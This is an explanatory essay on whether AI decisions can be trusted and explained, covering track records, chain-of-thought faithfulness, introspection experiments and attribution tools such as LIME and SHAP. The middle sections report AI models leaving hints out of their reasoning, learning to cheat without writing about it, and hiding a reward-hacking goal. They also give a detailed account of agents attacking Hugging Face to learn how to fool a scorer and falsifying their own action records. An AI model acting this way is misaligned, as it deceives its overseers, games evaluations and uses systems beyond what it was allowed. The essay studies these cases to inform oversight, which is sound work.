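*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) replies to the claim that humans are uninterpretable too. Lipton points out that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California, and that people who say humans can't explain their actions still ask others to explain theirs. He thinks humans and linear models are interpretable in nearly opposite ways. A linear model is simple but cannot explain how the world works, while a person can explain this but has no short list of weights to inspect. His argument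 shows that human explanations are worth having, but not that they accurately describe what caused a decision.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) finds that human and AI explanations differ in how they affect later decisions. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience, then hires someone with even less, can expect criticism. People know this and tend to make later decisions that fit the reasons they have given, so even a reason that was inaccurate at first can become a good guide to what the person will do next. Peters contrasts this with a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate explanation program reports that it used age. Age and ethnicity are correlated, so the explanation sounds right and even predicts many of the outputs. But the explanation program has no influence on the system it describes, so the explanation will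 stay wrong until a programmer corrects it.

Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and notes that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Still, this limited claim is enough to reject the view that machines are always at least as transparent as people.

The other premise is also doubtful. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations call for a higher standard for algorithms. One reason for caution is that people have a lifetime's experience of other people. A driving examiner can pass someone after less than an hour because the examiner already knows how people see, what frightens them and what they do at an unfamiliar junction. An hour of equally good driving by a machine would be much weaker evidence of how it would handle the next junction. A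 biased model can also harm more people than a biased loan officer can, because a bank may use the same model for every applicant.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), Peters argues that trust doesn't always require understanding. Parents, he points out, are usually liable for damage done by a three-year-old whose brain they don't understand. Developers can likewise take responsibility for an opaque system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. Scientists can't fully observe their own thinking either, which is partly why they check each other's work. But the trust people place in each other doesn't automatically extend to a machine, which needs its own record or checks.

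### Storms, cars and proofs

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. The center ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, as AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model's forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well.

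Forecasting a storm's track is close to an ideal case for trusting a model on its record. Within days, everyone can see where the storm went. A forecast doesn't change the storm's course, and the model receives the same kind of weather data whether or not anyone is scoring it. Forecasters also consult other models before they issue a warning, so one bad forecast needn't lead to a bad decision. The main weakness is that the record contains few independent cases. The Atlantic has only a dozen or so named storms in a season, and successive forecasts of the same storm are often wrong in the same way.

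Waymo's driverless cars have a much larger record and no human driver to catch mistakes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers. That is strong evidence about injuries on the kinds of trip the cars have been making. The evidence about deaths is thinner, because Americans die on the road at a rate of slightly more than one per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles.

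A good average can also hide bad behaviour in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not have counted against its injury record. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, because the record supported city driving better than freeway driving, and Waymo and the regulator could separate the two.

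If a computer can check a mathematical proof, nobody has to rely on the prover's track record. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a fairly small program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules. The check is the same whether the prover is a famous mathematician or a neural network that is usually wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45 per cent came with code that a computer could check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*). The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Later that month, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean within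 a day.

People still have to trust the checker and make sure that the statement in Lean means what they think it means. The guarantee covers only that statement. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes computer-checked proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries. One result shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't show that they do anything useful. Most of what people ask of AI, such as a fair hiring decision or good medical advice, has no precise statement to prove.

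### When a record is enough

Where nobody can check each output, people have to rely on the system's past performance. The arguments and cases above suggest five conditions for doing so without understanding the system:

- There are *many comparable cases*, enough to reveal failures at the rate that matters.
- *Failures are visible*. Unnecessary surgery that looks like a cure never enters the record.
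- *Losses are tolerable*, because people learn the failure rate by letting failures happen.
- *Conditions are stable*, so that the system and its surroundings stay much as they were when it earned the record.
- The system *does not behave differently when watched*.

General-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can meet the first three in a narrow job. A company that uses an agent to sort invoices will soon have thousands of similar cases, can check a sample by hand, and can deny the agent permission to make payments. The same agent fails all three if the company gives it whatever work comes up. Success at sorting invoices is weak evidence that the agent can negotiate a contract, a mistake in a long report may go unnoticed, and an agent that can send email and run code can do irreversible damage.

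Even in a narrow job, a system's behavior may not stay stable. Developers replace their models every few months, and the old model's record doesn't show that the new one is reliable. New tools or instructions can also change what an agent does, even if its weights stay the same. A company can deal with this by testing again after each change, at some expense.

Language models can often tell tests from real use, so more testing does not solve the last problem. A good record in real use is better evidence, and the hurricane model and Waymo's cars each have one. But a capable agent might also behave well while the stakes are low and differently once it has more to gain, much as a swindler may repay several small loans before disappearing with a large one. Nobody has shown that today's agents do this, but a clean record can't rule it out, because it would look the same either way. Telling the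 two apart requires some evidence of *why* the agent has behaved well, and the easiest way to get it is to ask the agent.

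## When a model explains its own answer, is that how it reached it?

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is useful evidence only if it describes what produced the behaviour. People's explanations of their own behaviour often do not, and psychologists found ways to show this long before machines could produce such explanations.

### Stockings, faces and jam

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it could have made a difference.

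In another of their studies, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, eight cues of this kind doubled how often students gave the target words, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

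Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people explain their responses, they mostly report a cause they judge plausible rather than one they observed. If the real cause happens to be plausible, the report is correct, but a stranger could have made the same guess. In a 1931 experiment that fits this account, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

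Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. The stockings survey also can't show which shoppers were influenced by position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who explained their choices wrongly. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three of the pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

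Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made. Some praised features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick on shoppers with jam and tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

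These explanations are *post-hoc rationalisations*, plausible accounts given after a decision that don't describe what produced it. An explanation that does match the process is *faithful*. "Because it was on the right" sounds absurd, but it would have been a faithful explanation for many of the stocking choices, so how convincing an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. The psychologists could identify the rationalisations because they had controlled the real cause, and researchers who study language models have borrowed this method.

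### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Researchers can sometimes also look directly at how a language model reaches an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how particular patterns of activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, led to its answer to "What is 36 + 59?" The researchers found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

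When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the researchers had found no step in which the model carried anything.

The model learned to add and to explain addition from different examples. Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text. After "36 + 59 =", the right prediction is 95, and training rewards any internal method that produces it. After a question about how someone got 95, the right prediction is whatever a person would write, and people write about carrying the one. Neither kind of example compares the explanation with the model's own method. No one could have written an example that did, because nobody knew the method until researchers traced it. The model's explanation is therefore much like the students' remarks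 about Tide, a plausible account of how someone might have arrived at the response.

This is one sum in one small model, and Anthropic admits that its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, so the researchers could have missed some schoolbook addition. But they also tested whether the patterns they found affected the model's answers. In a related task, where the model had to complete a publication year, they replaced the pattern for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9". The model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if that pattern sets the last digit.

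The explanation was false only because the model had not reached its answer that way. If it had written out the carrying before it answered, and used those steps to get to 95, the same words could have been faithful. So the reasoning a model writes before answering has a better chance of being faithful than an explanation it gives afterwards.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning text doesn't always match how the model reached its answer either. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64 by first finding the square root of 64, as it wrote. They then asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, which was too hard for the model to calculate. The user claimed to have got 4, though the correct answer is 3. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives exactly 4, but inside the network it had worked backwards from the user's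 answer.

Tracing how a model reached a single answer takes hours, so most researchers instead add something to the prompt that is likely to sway the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues made this method well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 biased multiple-choice prompts. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The biases lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

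Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Some of these switches would have happened without the hint, so they estimated how many from switches to answers that no hint suggested, and adjusted the rate of mentions.

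Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning text that left out the hint was longer on average than the text that disclosed it, so the omissions were not due to lack of space. Chen's team also trained a model in six artificial settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

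More recent results look better, but they are hard to compare with earlier ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of the answers it influenced, almost twice the earlier rate of 39 per cent for nominally the same model. The paper suggests three reasons. Its hints were more explicit, the company that served the model may have updated it, and the language model that judged the reasoning text counted more things as an acknowledgement. At least two of these have nothing to do with how faithful DeepSeek R1 is. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and neither figure measures the share of a model's reasoning that is true. Even at the higher rate, DeepSeek R1 did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers it influenced.

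Comparisons within a single study are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gave different models the same cues and found that reasoning models mentioned them significantly more often than other models. The suggested explanation is that developers train reasoning models largely with rules that check the final answer, which leaves less incentive to write text that merely pleases a reader. However, what users see may be less informative than the reasoning text, because a model can acknowledge a cue while it reasons and leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this mismatch in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

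Models also rationalise when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments had to be wrong, and the pattern of answers suggested that the model was leaning towards yes or no before it considered the facts. Such contradictions appeared in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model failed to mention three in four of the planted hints, so a model that does well on one test may still do badly on the other.

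A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation isn't necessarily lying. The hint may have changed its answer without the model representing it as a reason, just as the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers without their realizing it. Or the model may represent the hint but have learned in training not to mention it. Researchers can't tell these cases apart with hint experiments, although only the second would suggest deception.

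### Text a model needs

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, because the activations pass through a fixed number of layers. Each piece then becomes part of the input for the next. If a problem takes more successive steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, it can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, but to multiply two eight-digit numbers, it has to write out partial products and add them up.

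In the multiplication, the text is part of the process that produces the answer, so changing a partial product will usually change the result. In a typical hint experiment, the model can take the answer from the hint in a single pass, so the text only accompanies the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used this difference as a test. They cut a model's reasoning text short or inserted a mistake, then made the model answer. On some sets of questions the answer almost always stayed the same, so the model evidently hadn't needed the text. On algebra word problems the answer often changed.

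A model's written reasoning is better evidence of how it reached an answer when it needs that text to get there, because it can't leave out the important steps and still get the answer. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in 2025. They took a kind of hint that models often fail to mention and made it complicated enough that a model had to do some work to extract the answer. The models' reasoning text then almost always showed that they were using the hint. This is fairly reassuring for someone watching for dangerous behaviour, because planning a long attack, like multiplying large numbers, takes more working out than copying an answer does.

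A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of how it reached an answer. The model may need to write down the steps of a plan but not why it is pursuing the plan. As models get better at solving problems without writing, they need the text for fewer tasks. Developers can also accidentally make the text less reliable. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its reasoning text revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to cheat without writing about it.

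### Can a model detect its own states?

A model could explain itself better if it had some access to what happens inside it, which researchers call introspection, instead of relying on what people usually write. This is possible in principle, because a language model computes each new word partly from activations it produced earlier. But models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, so a fluent description of an inner state isn't evidence of introspection by itself. To test for introspection, researchers have to know what state the model is in and check whether its description matches.

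In 2025, Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, tested whether a model can report its own internal states by creating those states himself. For *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, he recorded a model's activations in response to a word and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern for that word's meaning. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered. The model passed only if it reported a thought *before* naming the concept, and named the right one. If it could name the concept first, it could have written about bread, for example, and inferred from its own words that someone had injected bread.

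The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, passed about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the layer and strength that worked best. When the pattern was too weak the model missed it, and when it was too strong the model often wrote confused text. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. Lindsey also checked that injections didn't make the model say yes to everything, by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. So the ability seems to be real but unreliable.

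Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he also injected the word's pattern into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model was apparently consulting its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, which is more than the people with the photographs did, but any reason it invented was still a rationalisation.

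Later work suggests that models detect something fairly crude. Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the injection experiment with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Performance collapsed when they put the question in a different form, such as multiple choice. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was. It chose correctly among four levels up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

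A model that can notice that something has changed may still not know how it reached an answer. None of these experiments shows that a model could report the two routes by which it added 36 and 59. A model may also fail to report something that it is able to report. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated judges that score models in training. The model tended not to reveal the goal when researchers asked directly, but they found signs of it in the activations.

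### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators tried to find out why by reading what the agents had written while they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices, where the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

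The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents' reasoning text suggested that they hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the answer by a forbidden route, but OpenAI wasn't running any such check. Without the reasoning text and the messages, investigators would have had great difficulty discovering that hundreds of agents had this motive, because their actions alone would naturally suggest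 that they wanted to steal the answers.

The agents' behaviour supports this reading. Well before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the required answer for any of their tasks and could have submitted it for full marks, so the need for answers does little to explain why they went looking for more. They also put a great deal of effort into altering the records of their own actions, which makes sense if they expected a scorer to read those records.

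Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several motives:

| Motive found in the reasoning text | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

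The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want a transcript to learn about the scorer.

The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that they were doing something nobody had authorised. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering, although agents on both sides of that exchange were using systems they had no right to use. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

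The figures in the table are rough. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and they had no time to check the motive labels carefully. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. The general finding is more secure, because it also rests on passages the investigators read themselves and on what the agents did.

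The investigators also worried that agents had tampered with the transcripts. About 7 per cent contained false records of actions, which agents had produced while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. They searched separately for agents planning to falsify their reasoning text and found none, though one agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The investigators suspect that the agents ignored their reasoning text because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it. If so, the text was informative partly because the agents had never learned to write it for a reader.

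On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had set the questions and the dates, and could remove material from the report. One said that nobody could call the result independent. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the inquiry could establish what the agents were trying to do, but not much about why they were disposed to do it.

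That gap matters most for the agents' excuses. The agent that called the attack outside its scope justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Those may have been its real reasons. But OpenAI called the main model a "highly-persistent internal model", and a model with a strong tendency to keep going might have continued anyway and written down any available justification, as people did with the swapped photographs. To find out, investigators would have to change the supposed cause, for instance by running the agents again with no peers to imitate, and see whether they still attacked. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model and closed it even to its own researchers.

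## Do explanation tools show how a model decided?

A lender, unlike the Hugging Face investigators, can rerun its model as often as it likes with any input changed, and many explanation tools rely on this. These tools are separate programs that analyse a decision after the model has made it, and most produce *attributions*, scores for how much each input contributed to the output. The best-known tools are LIME, SHAP and saliency maps.

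### A simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain why a classifier put a document under some topic, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few words. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

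L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, and L measures how badly g imitates it on the copies. The function π makes copies closer to the original document count for more, and Ω penalizes complexity. The words with the largest weights in g are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages they had held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection, so the accuracy score hid the problem. LIME is most useful in cases like this, where it gave the researchers a lead they could confirm by counting words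 in the training data.

But a LIME explanation holds only near the case it was fitted to. In the invented lender's three-neuron network, a weighted sum would give a late payment a weight of −0.47 if it were fitted closely around the applicant with six-year-old accounts, but +0.13 if it were fitted closely around the applicant with two-year-old accounts. Each weight is correct for its own applicant, but a loan officer who applied the first to the second applicant would get both the size and the direction of the effect wrong.

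Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but people who receive a LIME explanation usually don't know where it stops being accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that a model may be too irregular for a weighted sum to fit, even for inputs close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing users the result.

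### Two lenders with the same explanation

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings. The method starts with no information about the case, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The result depends on the order, so it averages over every possible order. The attribution for input i, called its Shapley value, is

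φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the output from adding i to S.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each input one number, its attribution, and add these numbers up, only SHAP has three properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a starting value. A missing input gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, that input's attribution doesn't fall.

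These are sensible requirements for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee an answer to what an applicant wants to know. Suppose one lender approves anyone who has low debt *and* a steady job, and another approves anyone who has low debt *or* a steady job. Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

| What the applicant has | "And" lender | "Or" lender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 1 |
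| Steady job only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an applicant who has both factors is compared with one who has neither. The two factors can be added in either order, and each order counts for one half. At the "and" lender, the first factor added changes nothing and the second changes the answer from 0 to 1. Each factor comes second in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. At the "or" lender, the first factor added changes the answer from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each factor's value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The explanations are identical, but if the applicant loses the job, the "and" lender refuses the loan and the "or" lender still approves it.

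The arithmetic is right in both cases, but Shapley values divide the credit for the difference between two applicants. Someone who expects to lose a job wants to know what happens when one factor changes and the other stays the same. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar point using the example of a person who calls a creature a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. One number for legs and one for wings can't express that condition.

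A different starting point would give these two lenders different scores. If half of all applicants have low debt, half have a steady job and the two are independent, then measuring against the average applicant gives each factor a score of 3/8 at the "and" lender and 1/8 at the "or" lender. The scores therefore depend on the starting point, which the formula doesn't specify. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) emphasises that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof applies only once someone has decided what the model outputs when some inputs are missing. Another option is to report a separate score for each combination of inputs. The combination of low debt and a steady job would score +1 at the "and" lender and −1 at the "or" lender. But a model with 20 inputs has about a million combinations, too many for anyone to read.

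An attribution of zero can also mislead. Suppose a lender gives every existing customer a score of 1, while new customers score 0 if they rent their home and 4 if they own it. If the four groups are equally large, the average score is 1.5. For an existing customer who rents, adding the fact that they are a customer first lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, and adding it second raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. These changes average to zero, so being a customer has a Shapley value of zero, while renting has a value of −0.5. Yet being a customer fully determines this person's score, and renting has no effect on it.

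*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no models with any number of inputs from three up. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models with continuous outputs in which the only relevant input scores zero. Researchers built all these models as examples, so the results don't show how often trained models behave this way.

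### Maps of a network that had forgotten everything

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that affected a classifier's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. Other kinds process the gradient further, often to make the map cleaner.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, until nothing learned was left. If a map reflects the network's reasons, it should change as the weights are replaced. The maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same throughout. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed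 result. Its map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise its shape. The paper compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. Outlines look convincing because people recognise objects by them.

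Later work made the test look less decisive. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the results depend on the images used, so researchers can't rank methods by this test alone. A map can also pass because it depends on the network's weights, yet still reveal little about the decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. At best, a map like this shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

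### Which tool to believe

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. One had seen a case where a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal according to one tool and against refusal according to another.

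To measure the disagreement, the researchers compared six tools on several models. One model was a neural network trained on data about 4,937 defendants to predict their rating from COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The network had only seven inputs, yet for 10 of the 15 pairs of tools, the two rankings of those inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of tools put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well about which large patches of the image mattered, but the gradient-based tools, which score single pixels, disagreed strongly with one another.

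Tools can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to this applicant's data, while a Shapley value describes the difference from some other applicant, so the two can correctly have opposite signs. But users need to know which one they are looking at, and many don't. When Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists how they settled such conflicts, 86 per cent of the responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or indicated that the respondent didn't know.

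A single tool can also give a different answer after developers retrain the model. If two inputs are closely correlated, such as income and credit limit, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on credit limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to each model, remain stable under retraining and place every input above or below every other. In 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, the most important input changed after retraining. The paper recommends averaging attributions over many trained models, which gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. The average is more stable, but it describes a group of models rather than the one used to decide the applicant's loan.

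All this assumes that the developer is honest. It is also possible to make a biased model look innocent to LIME and SHAP.

### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general and doesn't depend on the two lenders' yes-or-no inputs and simple rules. Suppose an analyst uses only the attribution for income to judge whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The analyst has one worst-case chance of being right for models in which income raises the score, and another for models in which income lowers it. Whatever rule the analyst uses to interpret the attribution, these two chances add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

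The theorem has conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline, such as the training data.
- If a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have on its own.
- The input can take a continuous range of values, and some of the baseline cases lie outside the range the analyst is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a family flexible enough to combine one behaviour near the applicant with a different one further away. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

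SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions. The proof relies on their use of a baseline, which makes an applicant's attribution depend partly on the model's predictions for people with quite different incomes. If a higher income helps the applicant in one model and hurts in another, a mathematician can still make the two models' attributions match by changing their predictions for those people, without changing their predictions for anyone with an income close to the applicant's.

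A worst-case theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such awkward models, and this one doesn't undermine attributions for linear models, which they describe correctly. So Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They checked how well each attribution method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it used single pixels, which hardly any user would ask about. The results for tables are more worrying, because credit and medical models work with tables.

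The paper instead recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on enough changed inputs to find out. If a model has ten inputs and its output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the cases in which changing the inputs by 5 per cent moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. For the two lenders, one run with the same applicant but without the job is enough.

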